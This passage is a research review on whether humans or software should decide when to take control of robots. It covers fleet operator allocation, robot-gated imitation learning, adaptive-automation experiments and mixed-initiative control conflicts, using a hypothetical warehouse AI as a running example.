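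| Who chooses the robots | Saved with a good map | Saved if the map lacks the spill |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: order of arrival | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Operators, checking at random | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Software, with no checking | 6.0 | 0 |
| Software makes a list; operators check and may leave it | 9.0 | 5.6 |

The arrangement in the last row performs best with a good map and loses little with a bad one, but this result depends on operators being able to check with a five-second glance. If a check took 20 seconds, or if their screen showed only the faulty map, being able to depart from the list would help them much less.

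### Letting software assign the operators

Ranking robots by risk has another weakness: the robot in most danger may not be the one an operator can help most. Suppose help would reduce robot 12's chance of crashing from 90% to 80%, and robot 80's from 40% to 5%. If the two crashes would be equally bad, robot 80 should come first, because help would reduce its risk by 35 percentage points, compared with 10 for robot 12.

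*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) extended this reasoning to decisions over time. In its model, software assigns a few human operators to a fleet of delivery robots, so the software chooses which robot a human takes over. Each robot travels through a series of waypoints and may get stuck on the way. It then stays stuck until an operator helps it, but an operator can also drive a working robot to prevent it from getting stuck.

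The number of possible fleet states grows too quickly for a computer to work out the best assignment for each one. If each robot can be in 15 states, four robots have about 50,000 combinations and 25 robots have more than 10²⁹. Dahiya and colleagues therefore treated the problem as a restless bandit, a term that comes from slot machines. A gambler can play only a few of many machines, and "restless" machines keep changing even while nobody plays them.

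The standard shortcut is to imagine charging each robot a fee for an operator's time. A robot's Whittle index is the highest fee at which help is still worthwhile. In the example above, the indices would be 10 for robot 12 and 35 for robot 80, but the full index also counts how help affects later steps. The software assigns the available operators to the robots with the highest positive indices. It can calculate each robot's index separately, so it doesn't have to recalculate the others when a robot joins or leaves the fleet.

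The shortcut requires that if a robot is not worth helping in a given state, raising the fee never makes it worth helping in that state. Dahiya and colleagues found that this held for at least 940 of 1,000 randomly generated cases at each setting they tried.

In simulated problems small enough to solve exactly, with up to four robots and two operators, the index rule's average cost was within 13% of the lowest possible. In larger problems, with up to 25 robots, it beat three other rules, the worst of which waited until robots were stuck and picked among them at random. Once the indices were known, the index rule assigned three operators to nine robots in about two millionths of a second, while a rule that looked two steps ahead took about a minute.

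These results depend on assumptions that 60 simultaneous requests would violate. The model treats robots as independent, so one robot's trouble is no sign that another will soon have the same problem, and robots never block each other. It also assumes that the chances of success and failure are known, both with and without an operator. Some simulated robots had a 20% to 50% chance of getting stuck at every step, far more than would be acceptable in a working warehouse. The index works well when these probabilities are reliable, but it doesn't correct errors in the robots' map.

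Another approach learns from the operator, so it doesn't need such probabilities. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, reasoned that a person can choose well among a few robots but not among many. Their software watches which of four robots a person chooses to drive, learns to score each situation from those choices, and uses the scores to choose among 12 robots. As before, software decides which machine a human takes over.

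The learning rule treats each choice as a comparison, which matters because a person who ignores robot 12 may think it is fine, or may think robot 47 is worse. The chance that the person picks a robot is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so a robot that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. A simpler method assumed that every robot the person passed over needed no help. In a simulation with an artificial operator whose preferences the researchers knew, the comparison method picked the preferred robot 79% of the time and the simpler method 32%.

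Swamy and colleagues then had 12 people guide 12 simulated robots through hazards in a video game, sometimes choosing which robot to control and sometimes letting the software choose. The teams did significantly better when the software chose, and people found the job easier, rating it 4.50 instead of 2.92 on a seven-point scale. They also felt more successful, but this difference mostly disappeared after they saw their scores.

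A pilot study tested a milder version, in which the software highlighted a robot and left the choice to the person. People tended to find the suggestions confusing and preferred automatic switching. This is some evidence that leaving the final choice to the operator has drawbacks, although the study used a game in which a bad choice hurt nobody.

The learned preferences differed between participants. One participant's model favoured robots near the goal, where that person's robots tended to fail, and another's favoured robots near health packs. A warehouse would therefore have to decide whose judgement to copy. The software can at best match the operator it learns from, so if that operator always underestimates the risk of wet floors, the software will repeat the mistake across the whole fleet. People may also change their strategy as the fleet grows, and their choices among four robots would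 not reveal this.

### When a learning robot should get help

Robot training raises the same question of authority, and researchers have compared the two answers directly. In imitation learning, a robot learns by copying a person, who sometimes takes over to correct it. Each takeover gets the robot out of trouble and gives it an example to learn from. In human-gated learning the person decides when to take over, while in robot-gated learning the robot or the fleet's software decides when the person takes over.

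Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) tested HG-DAgger, the standard human-gated method, on driving. In an earlier method, DAgger, a weighted coin toss decided at every instant whether the car obeyed the human or the learning software. Because the human's steering worked only some of the time, the feedback was confusing and the human could start to overcorrect. In HG-DAgger, the human takes over when the car seems unsafe, keeps full control until it is safe again, and then hands control back. The software learns only from these recoveries and an initial set of demonstrations.

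The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from the same 10,000 examples of human driving and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than both DAgger and plain copying, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. This is good evidence that a person should have uninterrupted control during a takeover. It is little evidence about who should start one, because the comparison was with random switching, not with a machine that could recognise trouble. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where a person cannot quickly spot danger and react, which would rule out one operator watching 50 robots.

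Their method also collects data that could let software decide when to take over. It represents the learned driver as several neural networks and records how much they disagree each time the human steps in. It then sets a danger threshold at the average disagreement over the last quarter of these takeovers. Kelly and colleagues suggested that a finished car could use this threshold to pass control from the learned driver to a more cautious controller. Software would then be taking control from a machine, much as the warehouse AI would, but they left this to future work.

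*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot-gated method in which either novelty or risk starts a takeover. The software measures novelty by the disagreement among several networks trained on different samples of the human's examples. Risk means a low estimated chance of finishing the task. The method needs both tests because a robot can be in a familiar place and still be likely to fail, for instance when it has to fit a ring over a peg. The supervisor sets a target for how often the robot should ask for help, and the software calculates the thresholds from that target. The robot takes control back only when its chosen action is close to the human's and its risk is below a stricter limit, which prevents control from flipping back and forth.

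Hoque and colleagues compared this method with HG-DAgger and two older robot-gated ones. SafeDAgger hands control to the human when it predicts a large gap between the robot's action and the human's. LazyDAgger adds a stricter condition for returning control to the robot, so takeovers last longer. The researchers trained one simulated robot on the ring task with each method, then tested it 100 times without help. In a separate study, ten people each supervised three such robots.

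| Method | Who starts a takeover | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with three robots | Takeovers with three robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 57 | 5.1 | 10.6 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 24 | 3.0 | 22.1 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 48 | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 73 | 9.2 | 7.9 |

The three-robot result is more relevant to fleets. With the robot-gated methods, people played a memory game between requests, while with HG-DAgger they only watched the robots. ThriftyDAgger still produced almost twice as many successes as HG-DAgger. But SafeDAgger, which interrupted people twice as often as they would have stepped in themselves, did worse than HG-DAgger, which left the choice to them. Giving the decision to software therefore helped only when the software had a good trigger. Without either novelty or risk, ThriftyDAgger's score for a single robot fell from 73 to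 49.

With a single robot, ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger may come partly from extra teaching rather than better timing. Its cautious rule for handing back control meant that the human performed about 44 actions in each successful training attempt, compared with 20 under HG-DAgger. When a real surgical robot learned to route a cable around pegs, the two methods used similar amounts of human effort, and ThriftyDAgger succeeded only slightly more often, in 12 of 15 attempts compared with 10.

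Three robots can usually share one person. For larger fleets, *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) added a priority score. At each step, the software ranks all the robots and sends any free human to the highest-ranked robot that isn't already being helped. Once assigned, the human stays for a minimum time. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

Their preferred version gives human attention first to stuck robots, then to those in unfamiliar situations, then to those at risk of getting stuck. For an initial period, though, it puts stuck robots last and leaves them idle, because human time is better spent teaching a fleet that still fails constantly. A warehouse could copy this only if its robots were safe to leave where they stopped, since one blocking a fire exit would have to be moved immediately.

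In simulations with 100 robots, this version achieved a return on human effort up to 8.8 times that of its rivals. That measure is roughly the fleet's total performance divided by the human time spent helping it, so a fleet can score higher without getting more work done. A fleet that earns 900 points with 10 hours of help scores 90 an hour, while one that earns 1,000 points with 20 hours scores 50. If the extra 100 points include an avoided injury, the second fleet may be better. All four rivals also used software to assign the humans, so the result shows that a good ranking helps, but not that software chooses better than people do.

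Newer work tries to remove the fixed settings. ThriftyDAgger's thresholds aim at a chosen rate of requests, so a robot that had almost stopped failing would tend to keep requesting help. The method in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) instead learns from a person's past takeovers to predict when that person would step in, and it requests help less often as the robot improves. Scaled Autonomy learned which robot to choose in a similar way, and it has a similar weakness. If the person failed to notice a problem during training, the software may learn that such problems need no help.

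*HECTOR* (2026), a system for coordinating and supervising robot fleets, is more sceptical of automatic triggers. It treats human expertise as essential because no universal measure reliably predicts whether a robot's plan will still work once the robot starts carrying it out. It criticises many existing methods for limiting operators to static displays or to plans they see only afterwards, and calls for occasional, high-level oversight during operation. For the 60 robots, that could mean approving one plan to move them all away from the spill instead of driving them one by one. This would remove the queue, but a mistake in the plan would affect all 60 robots at once.

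## Laboratory experiments with one operator

The models so far represent the operator with a few numbers, such as the share of faults caught or the chance of an answer within a minute. Laboratory experiments keep the job the same and measure how real people are affected when a computer, rather than the person, decides when to switch automation on and off.

In most of these experiments, a person does several tasks at once, and a machine temporarily takes over one of them to relieve the person. This differs from an AI overriding another machine, because a subordinate machine has no mental workload to relieve and no confidence to lose. The results apply more directly to the operator who supervises the AI and may have to judge all day whether it should step in.

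### The effort of deciding

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tested whether deciding when to switch control is itself a burden. In a simplified cockpit on a computer screen, students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target, kept two fuel tanks at the right level and watched four gauges for faults. Only the joystick task could switch between manual and automatic control.

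Each of the two experiments had 40 student participants, and the researchers analysed data from 36 of them. In the first, a computer read the student's brain waves through electrodes on the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). Every two seconds it calculated the ratio of fast waves to slower ones, a measure of the student's engagement, and it switched the joystick task between manual and automatic control to keep engagement steady. In the second, students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic steering.

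Half the students in each experiment served as controls. Each had the same amount of automation at the same moments as a partner in the main group, but had no influence over the switches. Any difference between partners therefore comes from controlling the switches.

| Who controlled the switches | Reported workload | Error in managing fuel | Gauge faults noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own EEG | 58.6 | 160 | 87% |
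| A partner's EEG | 63.3 | 146 | 77% |
| The student, with the space bar | 73.5 | 183 | 89% |
| A partner, with the space bar | 60.5 | 128 | 82% |

Students who pressed the space bar reported a significantly higher workload than partners who got the same breaks without asking, and they managed the fuel significantly worse. They also reported a higher workload than the EEG group but did not perform significantly worse on any task.

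The relief seems to have come from not having to decide, and to have had little to do with brain waves. Students in the control groups who received somebody else's switches felt nearly as little strain as those whose own EEG controlled the steering. Pressing the key can't have been hard work, since most students kept the steering automatic for only about 7% of the time, or roughly six presses in a 15-minute trial. They probably got tired from watching their own performance to judge whether they needed help.

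EEG and space-bar switching were tested in separate experiments, so differences between the two groups of students could explain some of the gap. Bailey and colleagues also doubt whether a fixed ten seconds suited people who switched for themselves. They found that students who pressed the space bar more often also steered worse. They attribute this to the switching itself, but students who were steering badly also had more reason to press.

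*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) reviews work by Sauer and colleagues which suggests that letting a computer decide the level of automation is not always more restful. In 2012 they trained 36 people for three hours to run a simulated process plant, then tested them for four hours, partly in noise. Some participants chose the level of automation themselves. For others, the computer changed it when particular events occurred or when the person's performance dropped.

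No arrangement clearly produced the best performance. People who chose for themselves managed the plant more actively and felt more confident than the others. Those whose own lapses triggered the automation reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups. Johnson suggests that operators may worry about "being taken over" when they falter. Sauer's participants also had three hours of training, compared with 20 minutes of practice for Bailey's students, which may have made deciding easier. This is a guess, because neither experiment varied the training.

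### A robot arm and a gearbox

Most of this research has used tasks on a screen. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025) instead had people build gearboxes with a real robot arm. The title is a reply to a 2022 review by Gloria Calhoun, who argued for adaptable automation, which people control, and found ten times as many studies of adaptive automation, which the system controls.

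The robot held each gear while the worker inserted a shaft and bearings. It then placed the parts in the housing and inserted screws for the worker to fasten. The three groups differed only in who set the arm's speed. One group worked with a fixed speed of 65% of the maximum. Another started at 65% but could use buttons to choose 30%, 65% or 100%. For the third group, a camera tracked the worker's head and hands, and the robot updated its speed five times a second. It ran at full speed when the worker was more than 75 centimetres away, slowed as the worker approached and stopped at 25 centimetres.

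| Who set the speed | People | Robot's time per gearbox | Flow | Task demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: fixed | 10 | 446 seconds | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Worker | 11 | 381 seconds | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Robot | 6 | 320 seconds | 8.5 | 1.8 |

Flow, the feeling of being absorbed in a task, was highest with the self-adjusting robot. The workers with buttons found the job most demanding, but their demand ratings fell from 3.1 on the first gearbox to 1.7 on the fourth, close to the 1.3 and 1.4 in the other groups. The effort reported by Bailey's students might also have fallen with practice.

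Time was the only one of these measures that differed significantly between worker control and robot control, and it is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends directly on the arm's speed, which the experiment itself varied. Workers with buttons started at 65% speed, and although most quickly switched to full speed, any work done before that took longer. The group with a fixed speed could not reach full speed, and Berretta and colleagues call the comparison with that group "unfair".

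Workers felt slightly less safe beside the self-adjusting robot, even though only that robot slowed down and stopped for them. The difference was not statistically significant, but with six people in that group, the experiment could have missed a real effect. The experiment also tested only changes in a robot's speed, which are a much smaller step than a takeover in the strict sense, where another system replaces the robot as the source of its commands.

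### What sets off the switch

A system that decides for itself needs a trigger. Performance triggers respond to mistakes or slow reactions. Physiological triggers respond to bodily signals such as brain waves or heart rate, and event-based triggers respond to external events such as an alarm. Event-based triggers are simple but, as Bailey and colleagues point out, they ignore how well the operator is coping. Physiological triggers can detect mental effort even when the operator isn't touching the controls. A supervisory AI would be using a performance trigger if it counted robot 47's stops, and an event-based trigger if it acted on a report of spilled oil.

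*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) compared performance triggers with human choice in a project for NASA. Seventeen students kept two reservoirs within safe levels, clicked on a bar whenever it turned red, and reset any of four gauges that rose too high. Only the gauge task could be automated.

The simpler trigger automated the gauges when a reservoir left its safe range. The joint trigger also automated them when a student made errors on more than 10% of the gauge task or reacted unusually slowly four times in a row. In some versions the student decided when to take the gauges back, and in others the computer returned them once performance recovered.

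| Who started automation | Who ended it | Trigger | Points | Corrected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | None | 1,714 | 1,872 |
| Computer | Student | Reservoirs | 1,570 | 1,933 |
| Computer | Student | Joint | 1,367 | 1,869 |
| Computer | Computer | Reservoirs | 1,633 | 1,777 |
| Computer | Computer | Joint | 1,544 | 1,944 |

Students appeared to do best when they decided for themselves, but largely because of the scoring. They earned points for gauges they reset by hand and nothing for gauges the computer reset. When Montgomery added an estimate of the missing points, students no longer did better when they decided for themselves. Paying warehouse operators for each robot they rescued by hand would distort a trial in the same way.

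Students did better on some other measures when the computer started the automation. They correctly reset 86% of the gauge alarms when they controlled the switching, and 95% when the joint trigger started automation and they ended it. They also reacted to the red bar about a tenth of a second faster. No arrangement improved their control of the reservoirs, which was their main task.

The computer's switching also confused students. A mode error is acting as if a machine were in a different mode, which here meant pressing a gauge key while the gauges were automatic. Students made this error at about 1% of screen updates in automatic mode when they did all the switching, 6% when the computer started automation and the student ended it, and 9% when the computer did both. A warehouse operator could make the same mistake by trying to steer robot 47 after the AI had taken it over.

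In a second experiment, with 18 students, Montgomery tested a delayed trigger. It waited until performance had continued to worsen for two screen updates, instead of acting as soon as performance crossed the limit. Students spent about a fifth less time with the gauges automatic, and the share of alarms they reset fell only from 93% to 92%. When the task was hard and students had a time limit, they also had fewer emergency shutdowns with the delayed trigger. Each run in both experiments lasted less than ten minutes, so the results provide little evidence about boredom or fatigue over a shift.

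Some triggers require software to infer what a person intends, which is harder than timing a reaction. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* tested software that assessed the quality of air traffic controllers' decisions and offered support when it judged them poor. More support made the controllers more frustrated and less willing to accept the system, and did not improve their workload ratings. The paper concludes that software should help controllers combine information and leave the decisions to them, unless it becomes better at inferring their intentions. An AI that supervises robots has an advantage because a robot can transmit its planned route.

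### Suggestions, commands and prompts

In another arrangement in Montgomery's second experiment, the computer recommended each switch and the student made it. A tone signalled when to switch, and if the student ignored it, the display changed from white to blue and eventually to red. Students made no more mode errors than when the computer started automation and they ended it, even though control of the gauges again passed in both directions on the computer's cue. Montgomery suggests that pressing the key themselves kept students aware of the mode. However, they reset 90% of gauge alarms, compared with 95% when the computer started automation itself.

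Clamann's 2003 thesis, *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, compared suggestions and commands from a computer. Forty people with no air traffic experience did a simulated air traffic control task while watching gauges. The computer used their performance on the gauges to estimate their workload, then either suggested or ordered a change in the automation of the main task.

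While the automation was on, people did the main task significantly better if the computer had suggested the change. Clamann had expected the extra step of accepting a suggestion to be harmful when the automation handled demanding mental work such as decisions, but found no such pattern. This is good evidence that asking first need not hurt. However, the advantage applied to the automated periods, so it is unclear whether whole sessions went better.

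Professional pilots also respond to prompts to use automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 active-duty military aviators four tasks, any of which they could automate, either on their own initiative or after a prompt. Each extra 10% of time with automation was associated with a gain of about one point in task score, but it did not reduce the workload they reported. Starting the automation themselves had a stronger effect on how long they relied on it than following a prompt did. Their stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it.

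The aviators were more likely to follow prompts when their workload was high. This helps if the prompts are right, and partly answers Rouse's concern about operators being too busy to manage an aid. It is more worrying when a supervisory AI must ask permission before taking over a robot, because in a crisis the operator might be too busy to check the request before approving it. Ranes and colleagues did not assign people either to start automation themselves or to wait for prompts, so differences between situations could also explain some of their results.

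Newer designs combine several of these arrangements. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with three modes. It can monitor and inform, recommend an action and wait for confirmation, or start an action and notify the controller, who may veto it. It chooses the mode from current and predicted traffic, the number of tasks and signs of the controller's mental state. The third mode resembles level 6 on the ten-level scale, but it applies only to non-critical support tasks, and the controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart. These limits draw on workshops with expert controllers. The paper does not measure whether the assistant improves controllers' performance.

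### Whether people choose well

The case for human choice is weaker if people choose badly. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), operators performed better when the experimenters gave them a fixed level of automation than when they could choose one. People who were better at controlling their attention preferred less automation. The paper warns designers that operators may want a different amount of control than they need. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025) discusses one possible reason, that people misjudge how hard a task is and so turn automation on at the wrong time.

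The reliability of the automation complicates the choice. In *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025), 45 people did four cockpit-like tasks for six minutes at each of five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The automation of a joystick task worked 50%, 70% or 99% of the time, depending on the participant's group. A sign on the screen showed when it failed. Participants knew it could fail but not how often.

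People generally performed better with more reliable automation and with higher levels of it. After each level, participants said which level they would have switched to if they could. Those who saw the automation fail repeatedly wanted less of it. But the experiment found no sign that the benefit of higher levels depended on reliability, so people with the least reliable automation may have wanted to give up automation that was still helping them. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a level at which the automation stopped helping.

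Participants never acted on these preferences, because the experimenters set every level in random order. The experiment therefore shows what people would like to do after a failure, but not whether they or a computer would be better at switching levels. The sign on the screen also made failures easy to see, but no sign would appear if robot 47 followed a wrong map.

The participants also reported better awareness of the situation at higher levels of automation. This is surprising, since people often lose track of work that a machine does for them, but the questionnaire's scoring may explain it. The score adds a person's understanding and available attention, then subtracts the demands on that attention. If automation lowers the demands, the score rises even if the person knows no more about what is happening. Bailey and colleagues tested awareness more directly by blanking the screen and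 asking what certain displays had shown. Awareness on that test did not differ significantly between EEG and manual switching.

### Why the results disagree

Reviews of this research do not consistently favor either the system or the person as the one to decide. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, examined 14 empirical papers, mostly about cars and aircraft. They report that performance tends to be better when the system decides, while awareness and trust tend to be higher when the person does. They also find that operators use automation cautiously and rarely change its level, much like Bailey's students.

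Findings about workload depend partly on how researchers measure it. Saghafian and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Sauer and colleagues in which people reported less workload when they controlled the automation, and a 2018 paper by Park and colleagues that combined people's ratings with objective measures and found the opposite. A warehouse's measures could conflict in the same way if operators said they preferred one arrangement but made fewer mistakes under another.

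The measured benefit of EEG triggers also depends on what they are compared with. Earlier experiments had found large benefits, but Bailey and colleagues point out that some of these compared a system that steadied people's engagement with one that deliberately pushed it to extremes. A system that harms performance is easier to outperform than a person using a space bar. One earlier EEG system had improved tracking by about 15% compared with fully manual control.

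In the largest recent synthesis, Johnson combined 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that changing the level of automation during a task improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations compared with manual work or fixed automation. This means a typical person with changeable automation did better than about 64% of people without it. Workload improved by about 0.5 standard deviations and trust by about 0.4. But Johnson included automation switched by either the system or the person, so these figures support changing the level without showing who should change it.

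Johnson finds the largest benefits for triggers based on the operator's state, followed by event-based triggers, with performance triggers the least consistent. The paper gives no separate effect size for each type, so it is hard to tell how large the differences are. The ranking fits the anxiety that Sauer's participants reported, but Bailey's EEG group did not perform significantly better than students who got somebody else's switches. The ranking may be different for a fleet, because robots don't become anxious when an AI counts their mistakes, which removes one of the main objections to performance triggers.

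Johnson recommends explaining each change to the operator and making it easy to override. An operator also needs the skill to take over, but none of the 35 studies measured skills over the long term. Only two tested whether people could do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between changeable and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline with changeable automation. If an AI handled nearly every takeover in a warehouse, the operator might go months without driving a robot and then have to rescue one.

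## Experiments with robot teams and teams of AI agents

A person supervising many machines, unlike someone doing a single joystick task, has to decide which of them to leave alone. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, tested how much it matters who makes that decision. They compared three arrangements on the same job: the robots decide, the person decides, or either may decide.

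### Two hundred search robots

Each participant supervised 200 simulated robots searching a wilderness for five missing people. Ten items from a backpack lay around each missing person as clues, and hundreds of unrelated objects were scattered across the map. Each find went into a queue on the screen, and the participant had to keep or reject it. A search lasted up to ten minutes.

The robots always steered themselves. Only the planning of where a group of robots searched, and how closely, passed between a human and the robots' own software.

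When the robots had the authority, they swept the ground in widely spaced lines and picked a new area when they finished. If the participant kept a backpack item, some of the robots searched closely around it until the participant had identified the missing person. Participants had no other way to direct them. The robots still depended on human judgement, because a clue waiting in the queue did not trigger a close search.

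When the participant had authority, robots that finished an area waited for new orders unless the participant had allowed them to choose their own areas. Under mixed control, the robots chose their own areas by default, but the participant could send any of them elsewhere, and either the participant or the robots could start a close search.

In the first experiment, 12 people did four searches each, with 200 or 400 unrelated objects on the map. Neither the number of objects nor the choice of who had authority made a significant difference to finding the missing people. More objects did lengthen the wait for a decision, which under mixed control rose from an average of 511 steps of simulated time to 2,059. Hardin and Goodrich attribute the lack of harm to the search to the size of the team, since plenty of robots kept looking while others waited for a person.

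For the second experiment, with 18 people, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the robots and halved their chance of noticing an object. This made a broad sweep less likely to succeed and human guidance more important. They acknowledge that these settings were less realistic. The settings also favoured the two arrangements that gave the person a say.

| | Robots decide | Person decides | Either may |
|---|---|---|---|
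| Probability of success | Lowest | Second | About 57% |
| Missing people found | Fewest | Most (tied) | Most (tied) |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Below 55% | 63% |
| Time robots spent idle | None | 18% | None |
| Steps to classify an item | 163 | 923 | 550 |

The probability of success is a calculated score, not a count of rescues. It multiplies the chance that a missing person is in a given place by the chance that a robot searching there would notice them, so the score is higher when robots search thoroughly near the missing people. Robots that decided alone covered the most ground but spent much of their effort in the wrong places.

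This is good evidence that a person's guidance helped under these settings. The evidence that mixed control is better than human-only control is weaker, because the two tied on the number of people found. The statistical test on the success score showed an overall difference among the three arrangements but did not compare the top two separately. Mixed control did require less management, which left participants more time for the queue.

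An idle rate of 18% means that about 36 of the 200 robots were standing still at any moment, because participants were busy, had not noticed that a group had finished, or could not find the idle robots on the screen. A warehouse might avoid most of this waste, without letting robots overrule anyone, simply by having robots look for more work after finishing an order instead of waiting.

Participants also misused their authority in a consistent way, often sending robots from the far side of the map when closer ones were free. In a warehouse, the operator could choose the place that needs attention and let the AI choose the robot. However, a bad choice in this simulation only wasted time, and there was no central AI comparing the robots with one another, as the warehouse AI would.

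### When operator and system reverse each other

With 200 robots, a person and the software can usually work on different ones. Disagreement is harder to avoid when both can take over the same robot. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) studied a single wheeled robot. A person could drive it with a joypad, or click a point on the map and let it drive there by itself. A separate program, the switcher, could transfer control from the person to the robot or from the robot to the person.

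The switcher compares the robot's progress with an ideal. A route planner that knows the map, but not any unexpected obstacles, calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The switcher subtracts the robot's actual speed to get an error, e, and keeps a running average, E, so that brief hesitations count for little:

new E = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × old E.

The largest error the switcher can register is 0.1 metres per second. A single reading of that size raises the average from zero to only 0.006. It takes about 20 such readings in a row to push the average past 0.07, the level the researchers treated as a serious shortfall. They replayed earlier trials in which people did all the switching, and chose the values for both settings that best matched when people had switched.

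The first version switched control whenever the average passed 0.07, and in a pilot test it interrupted people far too often. The final version uses fuzzy logic, which can treat an error as partly medium and partly large instead of applying a sharp cut-off. When the error is large, the switcher takes control from the current driver, whether person or robot, and gives it to the other. If the robot is reversing, however, the switcher leaves control where it is, on the assumption that the driver is getting out of a tight spot.

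Chiou and colleagues tested the switcher twice. In the first test, 16 people drove a robot to the far end of a simulated maze and back. In some places the researchers added noise to the robot's laser sensor to make it drive badly by itself, and in others they gave the operator puzzles about rotated shapes to make the operator drive badly. In the second test, 12 people in another room guided a real robot around a university building. They looked for hazard signs and stuffed animals that stood in for victims, and marked both on a paper floor plan.

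| Test | Who could switch control | Time | Reported workload | Switches per run | Switches by the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Operator | 418 s | 43.6 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Simulated | System | 392 s | 28.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Simulated | Either | 374 s | 33.2 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Real | Nobody: always driven by hand | 366 s | 38.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Real | Operator | 328 s | 25.9 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Real | Either | 350 s | 29.9 | 15.1 | 3.4 |

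Mixed control looks best in the simulation, but the figures for operator-only switching came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice may explain much of the gain. Under mixed control, the automatic switcher started only about a tenth of the switches, and none for four of the 16 participants. Its presence may still have helped, since most participants said they trusted it to get the robot moving if they neglected the robot during a puzzle.

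The comparison between system-only and mixed control is fairer, because people tried both in the same session and in varying order. Letting the operator switch too saved 18 seconds. People found system-only control slightly easier, which fits Bailey's finding that deciding when to switch is tiring in itself.

In the real building, the advantage of mixed control disappeared. Operators who did all the switching themselves were significantly faster than those who drove by hand throughout. Speed under mixed control did not differ significantly from either.

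Chiou and colleagues blame a "conflict for control" between operators and the switcher. Some operators left the planned route to read a hazard sign more closely, and others needed time to squeeze past a box that was missing from the map. The switcher detected poor progress towards the goal and switched the robot to driving itself, and operators who had not finished took control back. The switcher had to wait a couple of seconds after each change before making another, but this was too short to stop control from passing back and forth.

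The number of switches supports this account. Operators started about 11.7 switches per run under mixed control, compared with 9.1 when only they could switch, as one would expect if they were undoing some of the system's decisions. Runs with more system-initiated switches also took longer, but this is weaker evidence because an operator who was already struggling would have triggered more of these switches.

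This happened because the switcher was still measuring progress towards the middle of the room after the operator had decided to look at the sign. Similarly, an operator might stop robot 47 to inspect the floor through its camera, and an AI that detected only that the robot had stopped might drive it on. Chiou and colleagues suggest software that predicts what the operator is trying to do, clearer explanations for each switch, and a form of negotiation in which an operator could refuse to hand over control mid-manoeuvre.

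A longer waiting period would also give the operator time to finish, but it would delay a rescue if the operator had walked away. One untested compromise would require the AI to ask before retaking a robot from an operator, except to prevent a collision.

### How experience changes an intervention

An operator's power to step in is useful only if the operator knows when to use it. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems. Once in each system, they could redirect the robot by marking a waypoint on the map for it to drive to. When they did, they took over the robot's route, but it continued to steer itself.

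All participants watched the same recordings, in which the robot eventually got stuck or took a poor route. The recording stopped when the participant stepped in, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five with a lot. The more experienced people gave the robot time to free itself and stepped in closer to the point where it failed for good. The robot explored significantly more ground after their interventions than after a novice's or with no intervention. A novice's help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone.

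In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made its only serious mistake near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and few participants noticed.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, close to the most experienced group's 6.8, while the middle group gave 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 people answered this question. A warehouse that gave takeover authority to whoever felt most confident could easily pick the wrong people.

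The experiment included only five experts, and its statistical tests treat each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The limit of one intervention may also have exaggerated the harm from acting early, since a novice who stepped in too soon could not step in again.

Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help, while experienced participants were more willing to act without being asked. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate its operator's skill from their behaviour and adjust how much guidance it gives. In a warehouse, the AI might ask a new operator to confirm before taking over a robot that may still recover, but let an experienced one do so immediately. The operator's authority to take over would then depend partly on the AI's estimate of their skill, which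 they might reasonably want to see and challenge.

### Directing a fleet by request

An operator can also have authority over a fleet without taking over any single robot. In *HECTOR*, the operator directs the robots through planning software, and can add or cancel missions, change their priorities or deadlines, and assign particular robots to them. The software then divides the missions into tasks, forms teams and gives each robot its part. This is closer to a supervisory AI than the other robot experiments are, because the software coordinates the whole fleet and the human can overrule it.

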